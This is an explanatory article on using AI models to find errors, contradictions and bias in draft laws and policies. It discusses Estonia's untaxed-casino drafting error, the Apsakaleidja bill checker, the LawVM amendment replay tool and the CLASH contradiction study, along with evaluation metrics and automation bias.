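# AI review of draft government policy for errors and bias

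## What a review of a policy draft looks for and how it is scored

Governments make policy largely through bills, regulations, guidance and policy papers. Officials check drafts of these documents for errors before the government adopts them. Some governments and outside groups now also run drafts through a large language model (a "model" for short), an AI system trained on text that can read a document and answer questions about it. The model flags passages that may contain an error or a bias, and a person judges each flag. The same method works on rules already in force, where an accepted flag becomes a proposal to change the text. The OECD's *Regulatory design & delivery* describes using AI to draft legal texts and find inconsistencies in them as practical but still at an early stage.

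### Who checks a draft today

Policy officials in a ministry first decide what a law should do and write instructions for a legislative drafter, a lawyer who turns policy into legal text. Ministry lawyers check that the government has the power to do what the draft does, and impact assessors estimate its costs and effects. In Queensland, according to the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *3.3 Drafting process*, the drafter and the instructing official pass the draft back and forth several times. A second drafter, usually more senior, reviews it when it is almost final.

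Editors also review the text. Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), lists their tasks in *Editorial services*. They check every cross-reference within the draft and to other laws. They confirm that each amendment works when read into the Act it changes, and look for other amendments that conflict with it.

In the UK, Parliament may then check again through the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which examines the technical quality of statutory instruments but not their policy. These instruments are mostly rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. In the 2024–26 session, the committee examined 1,324 of them and reported 138, about 10%, to both Houses, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026). It reported 49 for defective drafting, 52 for breaches of proper legislative practice and 21 for doubt about whether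 the minister had the power to make them. The 10% is only a rough fault rate because it leaves out small slips, which the committee's lawyers handle by letter, and includes some instruments that only needed explaining.

Only one of the 138 was a draft that needed Parliament's approval to become law. Departments routinely send such drafts to the committee's lawyers first, and can fix the problems the lawyers find. This is some evidence that an early check by a second reader works, though departments may also take more care from the start with drafts that face a vote.

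Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told the Jamaica Gleaner for *Bad research, bad laws* (2026) that errors often pass because a ministry in a hurry gives the drafter weak instructions based on poor research. Small states often lack trained policy analysts to do that research. Daley often tells clients that they can choose a quick law or a good one. Haste also affects editors, because many of their checks only make sense on a final or near-final text. The Queensland department notes this in *3.5 Role of drafter* and warns that cutting the time for these checks can seriously undermine the quality of legislation. In the UK, repeated errors led departments to review their own checks. The government's reply, which the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments published in July 2026, mentions revised processes, updated training and more involvement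 of senior staff.

### The kinds of fault

The examples in this table are invented, to show each fault in its simplest form.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cross-reference or missing term | Section 2 refers to section 16(4), but section 16 has only three subsections | The draft |
| Contradiction within the draft | One section allows 30 days to appeal a decision, another allows 14 days for the same decision | The draft |
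| Conflict with existing law | A licensing rule relies on an Act that parliament has repealed | Other statutes and court judgments |
| False or invented source | A policy paper cites a journal article that nobody wrote | A search for the source |
| Wording bias | A rule on company boards assumes that every director is a man | The draft, and a view of what counts as bias |
| Unequal effect | A benefit accepts only online applications, which shuts out more older people than younger ones | Data on the people the rule covers |

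UK regulations on household tumble dryers contained two faults of the first kind, both reported by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments in its *Second Report of Session 2026–27*. The start-date clauses referred to regulation 16(4)(a) to (c), which did not exist, and a transitional period was given as "beginning with 10 April 2026 and 19th January 2027". Anyone with the text could see that something was wrong, but only the department could say that it had meant the period to end on 18 January. Such slips can be expensive. In Estonia, a drafting error left casinos untaxed.

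Two provisions contradict each other, in the strict sense, when they apply to the same situation and cannot both be obeyed. Other kinds of incoherence are similar. The committee's *Forty-sixth Report of Session 2024–26* records a set of planning regulations in which a provision came into force a day before the definitions it relied on, a problem that could be identified from the text alone.

Conflicts with existing law are harder to spot because the faulty clause can read well on its own. The Banking Act of Mauritius lets banks disclose client information in certain cases, one of which was defined by reference to an asset-recovery law repealed in 2024. Attorney General Gavin Glover said in an interview in allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) that a bank could have used the outdated reference to contest an investigator's request, delaying a money-laundering case. A bill of August 2026 updates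 the reference.

Sometimes a reviewer needs to consult several laws. A British order that raised pensions for civilian war injuries cited the section of a 1939 Act that lets a minister create a pension scheme. The power to amend a scheme is in the next section, which the order did not cite. The Ministry of Defence called this an oversight and a lapse in practice. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examined the Interpretation Acts of 1889 and 1978, found no implied power to fill the gap, and concluded that the order might be invalid.

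An invented source also looks sound. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, but the responsible minister withdrew it a month later because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). At least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC. The minister said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly verified them (Reuters, 2026). AI can therefore introduce the kind of fault that a reviewer has to find.

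The last two rows of the table both concern fairness, but they have to be checked differently. Wording bias is language that stereotypes, excludes or demeans a group, so a reader can point to the words. A rule with an unequal effect burdens one group more than another even though its wording is neutral, so rereading the draft can't settle whether a rule has this problem.

### How a model differs from a rule-based checker

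Drafting offices used software checks before language models were available. A rule-based checker applies tests written by a programmer, such as whether every cross-reference leads to a provision that exists. It gives the same result each time on the same text, and an official can trace each flag to a rule. It can find only the errors its rules describe, and it can miss even those. Lawmaker, the platform on which UK departments draft and publish legislation, has a validation function of this kind. In 2026 it missed several minor issues in regulations on boiler grants. Staff created several versions while dealing with these issues, and the software automatically recovered some old ones. The department told the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments that this may have contributed to the publication of a version the minister had not signed (*Third Report of Session 2026–27*).

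A more ambitious kind of checker tests whether a law's provisions are logically consistent. Someone first translates the provisions into formal rules, which software then checks. *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023–24 project by Jersey's drafting office to write computer-readable versions of draft laws for this purpose.

A model reads the draft as written, along with an instruction such as "list any provisions that contradict each other", and builds its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Because it was trained on a great deal of text, it can flag two conflicting deadlines that are worded quite differently, although nobody wrote a rule about deadlines. The same process can also produce errors. As The Next Web explained in its coverage of the South African case, a model without access to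 outside sources predicts what a citation should look like instead of looking up the paper. It can likewise give a fluent account of a conflict that is not in the draft. An office can lower this risk by supplying the relevant statutes or connecting the model to a legal database, but the review then depends on whether those sources include the right law.

Palmirani and colleagues list further problems. Some text-matching methods treat "Art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar, though their content may be unrelated. Repealed laws can count as much as current ones, and models can overlook the conditions and the "and" or "or" that a legal definition depends on. The list dates from December 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is now more useful as a set of things to test than as a description of how models perform. Palmirani and colleagues propose combining models with formal rules.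 *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested such a combination on US tax law. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found an inconsistency with only one of three prompting methods, while rules written in the logic language Prolog detected it more reliably. A model can help write such rules, but someone then has to check its translation of the law, because an error there affects every result.

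### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that a draft has 20 errors. A tool raises 30 flags, and 15 of them point to real errors.

- Precision is the share of the flags that are real problems: 15 of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of the real problems that the tool flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 combines the two in a single number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6.

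F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool can't score well by flagging everything. If 20 of a draft's 1,000 passages are faulty, a tool that flags all 1,000 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. The ordinary average of the two is 51%, but F1 is only about 4%.

All of this assumes that somebody knows about the 20 errors. Testers score a tool against a list of known problems, called the ground truth, and there are two common ways to make one. The first is to have experts read the text and mark what is wrong. They will miss some errors, and a tool that finds a real error they missed loses precision for it. Experts also disagree. A 2025 rule allowed certain prisoners an oral parole hearing only in "exceptional circumstances", and the Ministry of Justice maintained that this matched a Supreme Court judgment. The Joint Committee on Statutory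 Instruments read the same judgment, which requires a hearing whenever fairness does, and reported the rule as defective. With such disagreement, it is unclear whether a flag on that rule should count as correct. The second way is to plant errors in a text. The researcher then knows exactly where they are, but they may be easier to spot than the mistakes officials make.

Planted errors can also inflate a tool's measured precision, because they are usually more frequent in test sets than real errors are in actual drafts. The British figures, in which 49 of 1,324 instruments were defectively drafted, give a rough guide to the size of the effect. A tool that caught 90% of the defective instruments and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would raise about 172 flags, of which 44 would be correct, a precision of 26%. On a test set where half the instruments were faulty, the same tool's precision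 would be 90%.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but an office seldom should. A wrong flag takes up an official's time. At ten minutes each, the 15 wrong flags in the example take two and a half hours. A wrong flag does more harm if the official accepts it and changes a sound clause. A missed error is easy to correct while the text is a draft, but afterwards the correction needs a new legal instrument, which can be delayed for a long time. The UK Department for Transport admitted an error in its 2025 regulations on lighthouse charges and promised to correct it at the earliest opportunity. When it amended the same regulations in 2026, it forgot to make the correction, as the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments pointed out. Recall probably matters more for a bill about to go to a vote. A small team reviewing thousands of old rules may care more about precision, because it has little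 time to check false flags.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It leads people either to act on a wrong flag or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits the psychologist Mosier and colleagues with the usual names for the two forms of automation bias, commission errors and omission errors. Both have occurred in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older automated systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and researchers have since run experiments on officials who receive AI advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this recognition of human fallibility vague, and being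 aware of a bias is not enough to resist it.

Precision and recall measure only the tool, but the quality of the adopted text also depends on how the reader uses it. In the earlier example, the draft had 20 errors and the tool missed five. Assume that a careful drafter without the tool would find 12 errors, including three of those five. If she uses the tool, still reads the whole draft and judges every flag correctly, she removes 18 errors. If she judges the flags correctly but reads only the flagged passages, she removes 15. If she reads only those passages and also accepts three wrong flags, each of which adds a new error, the draft goes forward with eight errors, the same number as if she had worked without the tool.

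## Estonia's untaxed casinos and the AI bill checker

One extra word in an Estonian law left online casinos untaxed. On 3 December 2025 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, adopted a package of gambling laws that included lower tax rates for remote gambling, meaning gambling through an electronic device, usually online. The extra word limited the 2026 rate to games of skill, so online casino games, which are games of chance, had no rate. The mistake became public on 12 January 2026. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, then gave the law to two AI models, and both found the error. He later built a tool that checks every bill before parliament.

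### How the word got into the law

The Gambling Tax Act lists the kinds of gambling income that the state taxes and sets a rate for each. Remote games of chance and remote games of skill share one item on the list, section 1(1)(5). A 2023 act had set this item's rate at 7% from 1 January 2026, according to the older text of the law in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette. The 2025 package replaced that rate before it took effect and set lower ones for later years. The table translates the relevant lines. The last four come from Riigi Teataja's *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025).

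| Start date | Rate | What the rate applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026, as planned in 2023 | 7% | The amount in section 1(1)(5) |
| 1 January 2026, as adopted in 2025 | 5.5% | The **skill-game** amount in section 1(1)(5) |
| 1 January 2027 | 5% | The amount in section 1(1)(5) |
| 1 January 2028 | 4.5% | The amount in section 1(1)(5) |
| 1 January 2029 | 4% | The amount in section 1(1)(5) |

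Anyone comparing these lines could see that one was odd, though a parliament might want to exempt casinos for a year. The sponsors' explanatory memorandum, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse ja Eesti Kultuurkapitali seaduse muutmise*, shows that the exemption was a mistake, because it describes a lower rate for remote games of both chance and skill.

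Some accounts, including *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article based on an interview with Ilves, describe the fault as a missing word. Aivar Kokk, the member of parliament who alerted the press, also said that adding "games of chance" would have prevented the problem, according to SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). That addition would have worked, but the drafters' mistake was inserting a word that did not belong, since the lines for the other years name no type of game.

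ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* reports an account of the error by Tanel Tein, a leading sponsor of the bill. Tein said a Finance Ministry comment in September 2025 unnecessarily added the term "skill games", and a correction in November removed it. The term returned in the version for the second reading, the last stage at which members can amend a bill, and parliament approved that version. Tein was defending his own bill, but the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, who had opposed it, described the slip in much the same way, as "a small deletion error" that left an extra word in.

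The president signed the act on 18 December. Annely Akkermann, who chairs parliament's Finance Committee, said ministry lawyers, committee staff, members of parliament and everyone up to the president had read the bill, and no one had noticed the error. The act makes 50 numbered changes to the Gambling Act before it reaches the tax rates, which may help explain why. But Kokk said the issue had already come up in committee. Both statements could be true if the committee discussed the wording before the November correction and nobody checked afterwards that the correction was still in the bill.

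Akkermann saw two ways to repair the law, either attaching an amendment to another bill or passing a separate bill that removed the word. Tein introduced the repair, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*, and parliament approved it in February. The change deleted the reference to games of skill and took effect on 1 March. It did not cover the two months of tax already lost, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026).

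### What the error cost

Published figures for the cost range from €2 million to $28 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The Finance Ministry estimated an average of about €2 million a month, based on earlier receipts. It put the revenue at stake in January and February at €4 million, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*. The state budget assumed €27 million for the whole of 2026, which is slightly more per month because the forecast for 2026 was over a fifth higher than the one for 2025.

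The largest figure comes from an AINauten headline, *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia's AI 'Fuckup Finder'*. It is probably what Estonia would have lost if the error had lasted all year, since €2 million a month for twelve months is €24 million, or about $28 million at $1.17 to the euro. Correcting the error reduced the loss to about a sixth of that amount.

The ministry invited gambling companies to donate the tax they no longer owed, and by the time of the ERR report in February, eight of the 41 had paid about €497,000. Including the income tax due on these donations, the state received about €637,000, which leaves a gap of roughly €3.4 million before any later payments. Much of the gambling tax supports the Cultural Endowment, a public fund for culture and sport. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, later passed the donations on to the fund in its supplementary budget for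 2026. In August, Prime Minister Kristen Michal said the government had already replaced the money that culture lost through the mistake (SBC News, 2026).

### The dispute over responsibility

Ligi blamed parliament. The bill came from its members rather than the government, so it skipped the usual rounds of approval between ministries, which he thought made such mistakes more likely. Tein blamed Finance Ministry officials because their comment had introduced the word.

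In March 2026 the Riigikogu Chancellery, parliament's administrative office, dismissed Piia Schults, the adviser responsible for the text. It accused her of negligence and of harming parliament's reputation by talking to a journalist, whom she had told that a law needs time to mature and that a single wrong word can do great damage. Schults called the mistake "terrible" and the first of its kind in her 32 years as a committee adviser. According to Estonia News' *Official dismissed over faulty gambling tax legislation to contest the decision*, she also said she would go to court and that her remarks to the press seemed to have been the main reason for the dismissal. The Chancellery's director, Antero Habicht, called the step unavoidable because trust had broken down. SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* reports that Ligi thought the punishment too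 harsh. The speaker of parliament had advised against dismissing her.

Külli Taro, interviewed as an expert by Estonia's public broadcaster, divided the responsibility differently in ERR News' *Expert*. She said members of parliament answer for the laws they pass, and the committee should read its bills thoroughly. But any member may propose a law, and none has to be a lawyer, so the Chancellery must make sure the text is sound. The committee's adviser has to check that it matches the amendments exactly. Schults said the process had been too rushed for that check, but Taro pointed out that the second reading ended on 19 November, which left more than a week when only technical corrections were still possible.

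A second reader, human or machine, would have been most useful during that interval. A check just after the November correction would have found nothing wrong, because the word had been removed. Only a check of the text that members were about to vote on could have caught the error.

### Ilves's test with Claude and Gemini

Ilves heard about the error on the news and wondered whether AI would have caught it. He gave the existing law and the newly passed amendment to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. He said both found the problem immediately.

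Two models from different companies found the error in documents that many people had read without seeing anything wrong, which is evidence that widely available models could catch it. The law taxed remote gambling but gave no rate for part of it, which is not strictly a contradiction. To notice the gap, a reader has to connect the list of taxed income with the list of rates, or spot the odd line among several similar ones.

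But the test is weak evidence of how the models would have done in November 2025. Ilves already knew that the law contained a costly error, so he could choose the two documents that would reveal it and ask about inconsistencies, which was the right question for this fault. An official checking a bill doesn't know whether it contains an error, what kind it might be, or which other laws to supply. If the models could search the web, they might also have found news reports about the mistake.

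A bigger gap is the lack of information about false flags. Ilves has described one correct flag from each model but not how many other passages they flagged. A model that listed the casino error among 40 doubtful points would also have found it, but a hurried adviser might never have read that far. The test therefore shows 100% recall on a single known error and does not measure precision.

A more informative test would use the bill as it stood before the final vote and mix it with other bills from the same months. The models would get the same general instruction for every bill, and experienced drafters would judge every problem they flagged without knowing which bill had caused the scandal. Researchers have measured how well models find contradictions in policy manuals and US tax law, but nobody seems to have published such figures for Estonian bills.

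### How Apsakaleidja works

The morning after his test, Ilves began to think about how to catch the next error. He built a tool and named it Apsakaleidja, roughly "slip-up finder". He is not a software developer, so he used Lovable, a platform that uses AI to write software from a user's description. He had a working prototype within minutes and spent three or four hours improving it over the rest of the day.

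The Riigikogu publishes bills as open data, which means that a program can request them directly from its database. Apsakaleidja fetches each bill and passes the text to a model with instructions to look for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences. It then sorts the possible problems into a report under three headings, which Ilves calls lenses:

- **Logic** concerns whether the provisions make sense together.
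- **Impact** concerns what the bill might cause, including effects that nobody intended.
- **Systematic coherence** concerns how the bill fits with the rest of the law.

Each problem also gets a risk rating. The first step was the hardest to build because the parliament's server often timed out before sending the full text of a bill.

The tool receives only the bill, which affects the three lenses differently. Many logical faults are visible in the bill itself. The casino error was partly visible there because the bill listed all the rates for 2026 to 2029. But section 1(1)(5), which shows that the tax was meant to cover games of chance too, was in the existing Act. Ilves gave that Act to Claude and Gemini in his test, so they had more information than his tool does.

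Systematic coherence is affected most, because the model is not given the current statutes. It could easily miss a reference to a repealed law, like the one in the Mauritian Banking Act. Ilves wants to add the full body of Estonian law but notes that bills "don't map one-to-one to existing laws". The gambling bill, for example, changed the Gambling Act, the Gambling Tax Act, an earlier act that amended the Gambling Tax Act, and the law on the Cultural Endowment. A checker has to find all of these and work out which version of each will be in force when the new provisions start.

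The bill's sponsors expected lower tax rates to attract foreign operators and raise revenue, while the Finance Ministry forecast that revenue would fall. A model reviewing the bill through the impact lens can point out that revenue might fall, but it can't tell which forecast is right. That depends on how companies respond, which the model can't determine by reading more text.

The tool's risk ratings come from a very simple prompt that asks the model to judge how serious each problem is, and no person reviews them. Ilves has acknowledged that "some of the 'high risk' things are very pedantic." A pedantic flag may be accurate, so it doesn't necessarily lower the tool's precision, but it still takes time to read. If trivial points often carry the highest rating, officials will learn to ignore it, and it will no longer help them find an error like the one that cost €4 million.

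Ilves posted the link to Apsakaleidja at seven in the morning, the prime minister shared it within two hours, and that evening Ilves demonstrated the tool on national television. Officials then told him they had used it to find and correct mistakes in bills they were working on. This claim is hard to check because *From Slip-Up to Solution* names no bill, shows no text from before and after a correction, and gives only Ilves's account of what the officials told him. Officials who found nothing useful, or who changed a sound clause because of a wrong flag, had less reason to write to him. It is likely that someone found the tool helpful, but these reports can't show how often it helps.

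Ilves built the tool in response to the error behind the casino exemption, when the law was already in force. Some later coverage gives the tool more credit than the record supports. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, writes that the tool flagged the problem.

Ilves has also considered emailing serious flags to committee chairs. He joked that a chair who ignored such a warning could not plead ignorance later. Emails could make warnings harder to overlook, but they could also encourage automation bias. After Schults lost her job over one word, officials might feel safer accepting a doubtful flag than explaining later why they had rejected it. They might also treat a report without serious flags as proof that they had done their duty. Such a system would need to record officials' reasons for rejecting flags, so that a careful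 rejection does not look like neglect.

Ilves expects governments to build their own versions into the software that ministries and parliaments already use, and to add the formal drafting rules that lawyers follow. He would also like an independent tool to continue under a neutral civic organisation, so that journalists and campaigners can check bills too. People in Poland, the United States and EU institutions have contacted him about the idea. He doubts that one tool could serve every country, because legal traditions and legislative databases differ too much. He suggests that countries share specifications instead.

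### What Estonia has adopted since

Staff at Estonia's parliament had some access to suitable AI tools well before the second reading. *The Estonian Parliament trains MPs and staff in using AI tools* (2025), published by the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, describes a pilot project, based on OpenAI models, that could search the parliament's database of bills and the state gazette. Users could ask what a current law provides, or what a bill contains and what stage it has reached. The parliament had also held five training events since late 2023, four of which drew an average of about 60 staff members. The IPU does not mention anyone using the pilot to check bills for errors, and a search tool helps with an error only if someone thinks to ask about it.

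After the error, Michal told Stokel-Walker that he had encouraged parliament to consider using AI tools to avoid mistakes in legislation. As prime minister, he does not run parliament's drafting process.

In March 2026 the government was consulting on an amendment to its own drafting rules that would require ministries to consider, before they write a law, whether automation or AI could help solve the problem at hand. *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) gives 1 May 2026 as the planned start date. A ministry planning a new benefit might have to consider whether software could process the claims, but it would not have to use AI to check the draft law. The rule also would not have covered the gambling bill, which members of parliament initiated.

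The supplementary budget also gave €10.98 million to Eesti.ai, a national programme whose aims include improving people's AI skills and making the public sector more efficient. The Riigikogu's announcement does not mention checking bills.

AINauten's summary goes further and says that Estonia now uses AI to spot legal errors before they become law. This is loosely true, because an independent tool checks the bills and some officials say they have used it. But the official measures described here don't make an AI check part of the legislative process. They don't require one, set an accuracy standard for one or specify who must respond to its flags. AINauten also says that the tool's accuracy in practice "still looks unproven".

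### LawVM and amendment replay

Another program, LawVM, found an error in Estonian law without using a language model to judge the text. It checks consolidated texts, which show a law with all its amendments included. Most people read this version, and in Estonia it is authoritative. But whoever produces it has to apply instructions such as "after this word, insert that phrase", and can leave one out.

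LawVM carries out the same instructions by fixed rules, a method known as amendment replay. It starts with an earlier text, applies each amending act in order and compares the result with the official consolidated version. Where the two differ, a person checks the amending act to see whether the publisher or the program made the mistake. As with other rule-based checkers, anyone can trace a flag to its cause, which in this case is a particular amending instruction.

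In *Riigi Teataja correction*, Elias Kunnas describes a case from the program's development. An amendment to the Auditors Activities Act that took effect on 17 January 2025 inserted a phrase meaning "or the audit of a sustainability report" into a provision that had mentioned only other kinds of review. The consolidated text omitted the phrase. Riigi Teataja examined the reported omission, agreed and added the phrase on 27 April 2026, more than 15 months after the amendment took effect. It also corrected the English translation.

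This correction is better documented than any officials have credited to Apsakaleidja. The amending act shows what the text should have been, the publisher confirmed the omission, and the public version of the law carries a dated correction notice. It is still only one case, and Kunnas says it does not prove that LawVM is complete for Estonia or that every difference it finds is the publisher's error. There is no count of LawVM's false flags, so its precision is unknown, as is Apsakaleidja's.

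LawVM could not have found the casino error in the published law. Parliament had adopted the words "skill game", so a correct replay would have matched the official text. Conversely, a model given only the auditing provision would probably not have detected the missing phrase, because the sentence made sense without it.

Replay might have helped catch the casino error while the bill was still in parliament. A program could have applied the committee's agreed changes to the previous draft and compared the result with the text for the second reading. If Tein's account is right and the committee had recorded the November correction as a change, the returning word would have shown up as a difference that no agreed change explained. Even a simple comparison of the November draft with the next version would have highlighted it. Neither check requires knowledge of gambling tax, but both depend on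 an accurate record of each change and on someone running the comparison before the vote.

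## Finding contradictions across many rules: tests on policy manuals and US tax law

The Estonian casino error was visible in a single list of tax rates, but other errors are contradictions between documents. For example, a ministry may shorten a deadline in its leave policy and forget that its overtime guide still gives the old one. A checker can find this conflict only by comparing clauses from different texts, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of clauses.

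One local government's personnel policies contain 1,755 clauses, which make 1,755 × 1,754 ÷ 2 = 1,539,135 pairs that could conflict. Suppose 100 of those pairs are real contradictions, and a checker finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless pairs. It would raise about 1,539 false flags, so its precision would be about 6%, or lower if it missed any of the 100. An official who spent ten minutes on each flag would need more than 270 hours to review them all. To reach 50% precision, the checker could wrongly flag only about one harmless pair in 15,000.

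Searching for one kind of provision is easier than finding contradictions because a tool can check each clause separately, as STARA did when San Francisco looked for outdated reporting duties.

### How CLASH narrows the search

*CLASH* (2026), by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that picks out pairs of clauses worth reading and then asks a model to judge each pair. Two clauses count as contradictory only if nobody could obey both. For example, clauses that give different officials the final say over the same request conflict, but a leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not, because they never apply to the same employee.

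The program first splits every document into sentences and treats each one as a clause. Many clauses are unclear on their own. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could refer to leave, overtime or purchases. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, therefore writes a sentence of context for each clause, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. In this example, the added sentence explains that the requests are for vacation leave.

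An embedding model then converts each clause, together with its context sentence, into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The program measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It can then find the closest matches to any clause without running a language model on every pair.

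But the closest matches often agree with the clause, and the one that conflicts with it may be just outside the list. CLASH deals with this by inventing an opposite. If a clause bars employees from scheduling leave in their last two weeks, GPT-5 mini writes one that allows it. The program takes the 50 closest matches to the original clause and gives each match x a new score:

score(x) = (1 − α) × cos(c, x) + α × cos(h, x)

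Here c is the original clause, h is the invented opposite, and cos is the similarity between two texts' lists of numbers. The weight α is 0.5, so the score is the average of the two similarities. A match with a similarity of 0.70 to the clause and 0.90 to its opposite scores 0.80, which ranks it above a match with similarities of 0.78 and 0.74, which scores 0.76. The program keeps the top 25 matches.

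For 1,755 clauses, this produces 43,875 pairs, or about 31,000 without duplicates, which is 2% of all possible pairs. GPT-5 mini reads them in batches and keeps any that might be a contradiction. The screening is deliberately permissive because the last step can't recover a contradiction that was dropped here, though it can still reject harmless pairs. GPT-5 mini kept 490 pairs from the local government's policies.

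Finally, a larger model evaluates each remaining pair separately. It also receives the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair, since policies often state a general rule and put the exception in the next sentence. Without this context, the model may report a conflict that the exception resolves. GPT-5.1, handling ten requests at a time, evaluated all 490 pairs in 73 seconds.

### CLASH's scores on known contradictions

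The tests used three collections. The first was the local government's 100 policy documents, including 29 unrelated texts added to provoke false flags. The second was 43 personnel regulations and policies from the University of South Florida. No one had a list of the real contradictions in these two collections, so the researchers inserted clauses they had written to conflict with existing ones. The third was 52 non-disclosure agreements in which earlier annotators had marked the clauses that contradict certain fixed statements, such as a statement that the recipient may keep some confidential information.

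| Collection | Known contradictions | Best model for the last step | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government policies | 100 planted | GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 76.0% | 0.840 |
| University regulations | 50 planted | GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 86.0% | 0.869 |
| Non-disclosure agreements | 409 marked by annotators | Llama-4-Maverick | 92.8% | 91.4% | 0.921 |

The table shows the best model for each collection, but an office would need its own test set to know which model to choose. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick did best on the agreements but scored only 0.607 on the university's regulations. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and a newer model might improve on all these figures.

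Context helped at both stages, though unevenly. On the university's regulations, the context sentences raised the share of planted contradictions that the program retrieved among the 20 closest matches from 74% to 98%. On the local government's policies, they raised it only from 80% to 81%. The invented opposites helped more there, bringing it to 88%.

Including the surrounding clauses had a more consistent effect on the final judgement. It cut GPT-5.1's false flags on the local government's policies from 29 to 5, while its correct flags fell from 81 to 76. Without those clauses, Phi-4, a much smaller model, flagged every pair that reached it as a contradiction, and was right about 92 and wrong about 214. With them, it made 65 correct flags and 9 false ones.

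Sami and colleagues tried giving the model search tools, having several models debate each pair, and using specialist models for different types of conflict. None of these designs did better than a single reading of the pair with its surrounding text. On the local government's policies, a model with search tools reached an F1 of 0.690, compared with 0.840 without them. The researchers think searching brought in unrelated passages, which the model used to explain away real conflicts. The simpler design is also cheaper for a drafting office to run and easier to inspect.

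With GPT-5.1, the tool missed 24 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local government's policies. Earlier steps filtered out eight, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16, usually because it classified the two clauses as covering different situations. Most of the missed contradictions were between documents. Across the models tested, the last step found 82–94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55–59% of those between two documents. An office most needs help with contradictions between documents, because an editor reading one policy at a time is also likely to miss them.

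### The gain over simpler methods

CLASH reports an advantage of 23 to 51 F1 points over two simpler methods in its introduction, but 23 to 59 points over one and 41 to 61 over the other in its conclusion. The detailed results support the figures in the conclusion.

The smaller gains are over DeBERTa, a natural language inference model, which labels a pair of sentences as agreeing, contradictory or neither. DeBERTa scored 0.611, 0.469 and 0.330 on the three collections, which is 23, 40 and 59 points below CLASH. On the two sets of personnel policies, however, DeBERTa replaced only the last step and judged pairs that CLASH had already selected, so the gaps of 23 and 40 points show how much better CLASH's final step is, not what the whole system adds.

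The other method is to give a model an entire document and ask for its contradictions. Mistral Large and Llama-4-Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions this way, but their precision was below 14%. Their F1 was between 0.201 and 0.232, while CLASH scored between 0.640 and 0.809 on the same contradictions. This test covered only contradictions within a document, because the models never saw two documents together.

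Most officials would probably start by pasting in the whole document, and Ilves's Apsakaleidja does something similar with each Estonian bill. The result therefore suggests that such tools may raise many false alarms, but the two models tested were not the strongest available. The published figures for this method do not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-6.

### Planted and real contradictions

As Sami and colleagues also looked for contradictions that nobody had planted. They added a fourth collection, 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's civilian personnel manual, with 2,449 clauses. Four models voted on the flags that matched no planted contradiction, and the researchers checked the shortlist against the original documents. They found none in the local government's policies, three in the university's regulations and two in the defence manual:

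- One university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another names a different form for the same report.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over their dismissal. Another lets them file one when the university has wrongly applied a regulation.
- A university regulation says employees must be in pay status to receive any pay increase. It also promises people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.
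- Two volumes of the defence manual set different performance ratings as the condition for a bonus.
- One volume ranks people on a re-employment list above military spouses in hiring. Another requires the manager to choose the military spouse if that person is among the best qualified.

The last is the clearest contradiction, since a manager with one vacancy and both kinds of candidate can't obey both volumes. Others are less certain under the strict definition, because an employee could submit both discrimination forms, and someone back from leave is in pay status again when the missed increase arrives. A drafter would still want to know about all five. The paper does not report that the university or the department agreed with the findings or changed any text.

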